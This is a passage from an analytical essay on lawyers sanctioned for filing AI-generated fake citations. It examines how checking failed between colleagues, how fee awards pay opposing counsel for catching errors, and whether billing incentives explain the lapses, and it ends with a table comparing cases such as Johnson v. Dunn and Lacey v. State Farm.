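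The May 2026 apology in *AFGE v. Trump*, a lawsuit over mass layoffs of federal workers, shows time pressure at a firm with an AI policy. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026) reports that Jason Greaves, a partner at Binnall Law Group, used Anthropic's Claude to draft a motion to block a former official's deposition, and cited "tight time constraints". Greaves sent the draft to an associate for fact-checking and reviewed the cited cases generally, but he didn't compare the quotations with the originals, and some were invented. As in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a partner brought in the AI text and a more junior lawyer was the safeguard.

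These explanations come from people trying to reduce a punishment, so some of them are probably incomplete. A lawyer gains sympathy by describing an illness or a deadline, but gains nothing by admitting that the client wouldn't pay for checking, which would embarrass the client and might disclose confidential terms. Lying outright is riskier. Wilner spared the individual lawyers in *Lacey* after full admissions, while Mealey's *Attempts To Hide AI Use Show Bad Faith* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California imposed $2,500 in sanctions on a lawyer who tried to hide the role of AI in his errors, and required him to file a declaration in every case in which he appears.

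### Who gets paid for catching the errors

In three of the six main cases, opposing lawyers spotted the errors. Lawyers who bill by the hour are already paid for checking the other side's filings, and may later recover part of the cost from that side. The amount recovered varies widely. Gordon Rees paid everything the other side asked for, while State Farm's lawyers recovered about a fifth of their costs in *Lacey*. ABA Journal's *Some law firms reap fees for opponents' AI errors* describes a case in Puerto Rico in which two solo practitioners filed motions with at least 55 defective citations. Several firms, including Paul Weiss and Sidley Austin, sought nearly $88,000, and the judge awarded $24,492.

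In September 2025, a California appeals court fined Amir Mostafavi $10,000, payable to the court, for briefs full of fabricated quotations in *Noland v. Land of the Free*. It denied fees to the opposing lawyers because they hadn't detected the fabrications. The denial gives lawyers a reason to look up each case before they answer a brief, since a firm that leaves the checking to the judge may collect nothing. It also seems fair, because lawyers who didn't notice a fake can't have spent much time exposing it. But their client may still have paid them to answer arguments based on invented law.

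Lawyers who expose a fake citation aren't guaranteed payment either. In *Nguy v. Jabil Inc* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Jabil's lawyers pointed out a fictitious case and asked for sanctions, but the judge only warned opposing counsel. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the penalties that Manasco listed at the start of the order include no payment to the prisoner's lawyers, who had exposed the citations. Federal rules can also prevent payment. Preston's lawyer pointed out that under the bankruptcy version of Rule 11, a party asking for sanctions must first give the other side 21 days to withdraw the offending paper. A firm that withdraws it in time avoids sanctions requested this way, though a judge can still act independently.

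Fee awards are therefore a poor way to pay for routine checking. Suppose it takes half an hour, at $500 an hour, to confirm that the 40 cases in an opponent's brief exist, and that one brief in fifty contains a fake. The client spends $12,500 for each brief it catches with a fake, and a court will normally reimburse only the work on that brief. The better reason to check is that the opponent may otherwise win an argument whose only support is an invented case.

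An hourly firm that finds a fake in the other side's filing also has an incentive to spend many hours on it. A motion for sanctions, a reply and a hearing are all billable, and a client who expects the other side to pay has less reason to object. That may be part of why the Puerto Rico judge cut the fee request by almost three-quarters. But courts that cut too deeply would discourage lawyers from reporting errors, especially those who work on contingency or represent prisoners for free and have no client to cover the shortfall.

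Who catches the errors also depends on the kind of filing. Opponents caught them in *Johnson*, the hospital bankruptcy and the Sullivan & Cromwell motion, where they had reason to respond to the filings. There was no round of replies in *Lacey* or *Hill*, so the person deciding the dispute had to find the problem, at the expense of the public or the losing side.

### Testing the billing explanation

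Only one of the six main cases has a public record of the lawyers' pay, and it doesn't fit the simplest version of the billing theory. Alabama paid Butler Snow by the hour, and by the earlier reasoning, an hourly firm whose client pays for checking never profits from skipping it. If the $195 rate applied, spending five minutes looking up the five citations would have earned the firm about $16. Cranford could have billed that time as legal research, but he didn't look them up.

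The low rate complicates this. If Reeves or Cranford could have sold an hour to another client for $600, about the average outside the hundred highest-earning firms, each hour spent reading cases for the state cost the firm $405 in lost fees. With $50,000 at stake, skipping an hour's reading would pay whenever the chance of being caught was below 0.8%. Nothing in the order suggests that the contract had reached its cap, which would have made checking even less attractive. Reeves blamed an error of judgment and Cranford an old habit, and neither mentioned money.

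A more general objection is that looking up a case takes very little time. Even if nobody paid for Cranford's five minutes, and the firm risked only $3,000, the median payment in Charlotin's database, skipping them would make sense only if the chance of being caught was below about 0.5%. Lawyers who file nonexistent cases therefore probably think the cases are real or that someone else has looked, rather than weighing the time saved against the risk. Pay could matter more for slower checks, such as comparing quotations or reading a whole decision. In *Lacey*, most of the nine bad citations were of that sort, with wrong quotations or page numbers attached to real cases, but the lawyers there hadn't looked up the cases either.

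Trust between colleagues explains more of the record. Copeland's outline, Reeves's edits and Cervantes's draft all went to longtime colleagues. In the first two cases the AI text also came from the more senior lawyer, so a junior colleague would have had to question a superior's research. Not telling the team that AI had been used made this worse. If Reeves had written "from ChatGPT, please check" beside the citations, Cranford would very likely have checked them.

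The subject of the filings may also have made people less careful. The motions or briefs in *Johnson*, *Lacey*, *Hill* and *AFGE* all concerned discovery or a deposition. Lawyers know this law well and often want a citation only to support something they already believe. Butler Snow argued for leniency because real cases did support its legal points. Manasco refused, partly because leniency on that ground would encourage lawyers who are already confident of their conclusions to rely on unverified AI.

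Contingency fees didn't prevent such errors, though they can make them far more expensive. Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes a lawyer for a class of plaintiffs whose motion to approve a settlement cited one nonexistent case. The judge fined the lawyer $250, but also found him inadequate to represent the class and struck the motions without permission to refile. Class lawyers usually take their fee from the settlement, so he may have risked his whole fee over a citation that would have taken a minute to look up. The Florida appeal is also hard to blame on hourly billing, since that lawyer was working for free.

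Billing could still contribute indirectly by increasing workload. An associate with an hours target, or a partner whose pay depends on the business they bring in, has reason to accept more work than they can do carefully. Preston's heavy caseload, Reeves's edits at 2:45 a.m. and the complaints about productivity in 404 Media's collection are consistent with that, but ordinary ambition, understaffing or a favor to a friend could also explain them. Lawyers on contingency or fixed fees can overload themselves too, because they earn more by taking more cases.

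Judges could learn more by asking for the time entries behind a bad brief. The entries would show whether anyone recorded a citation check, whether the firm wrote the time off, and whether the client paid for ChatGPT queries billed as "legal research". A judge could read them privately to protect the client's confidences. The detailed bills in these cases instead come from opposing lawyers seeking to recover their fees.

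### The cases compared

| Case | Who used AI | Who should have checked | Why the check failed | Who found the errors | Pay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Johnson v. Dunn* (Alabama, 2025) | Reeves, a partner, with ChatGPT | Reeves; Cranford, who signed; Lunsford, who supervised | Each relied on the lawyer who added the citations; Reeves ignored firm policy | Opposing counsel, then the judge | State contracts at $195 an hour, with caps | Three lawyers reprimanded, removed from the case and referred to the bar; firm released |
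| *Lacey v. State Farm* (California, 2025) | Copeland of Ellis George, with several tools | Both firms | Each assumed the other had checked; rush to file by noon | The special master | Not in the record | Briefs struck; firms to pay $31,100 |
| Gordon Rees (Alabama, 2025) | Someone other than an associate, with Preston's knowledge | Preston, who signed | Working alone in an unfamiliar field, with too many cases | Opposing counsel and the judge | Not in the record; firm policy barred charging for AI-created work | Firm paid $55,721.20; Preston reprimanded and barred from the case |
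| Sullivan & Cromwell (New York, 2026) | Not named | The drafters and a separate citation review | Lawyers didn't follow the AI policy; the review missed the errors | Opposing counsel | Not reported | Apology and a recheck of the firm's other filings in the case |
| *Hill v. Workday* (California, 2025–26) | Apparently Cervantes, with CoCounsel | Cervantes, who signed; Webb, who supervised | Nobody read the cited law; Webb trusted an associate of seven years | Apparently the judge | Not in the record | Cervantes sanctioned; Webb fined $1,001 personally |
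| Delaware ruling | Not reported | Three lawyers, including local counsel | Local counsel received the brief at the last minute | The court | Not reported | $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers; local counsel spared |
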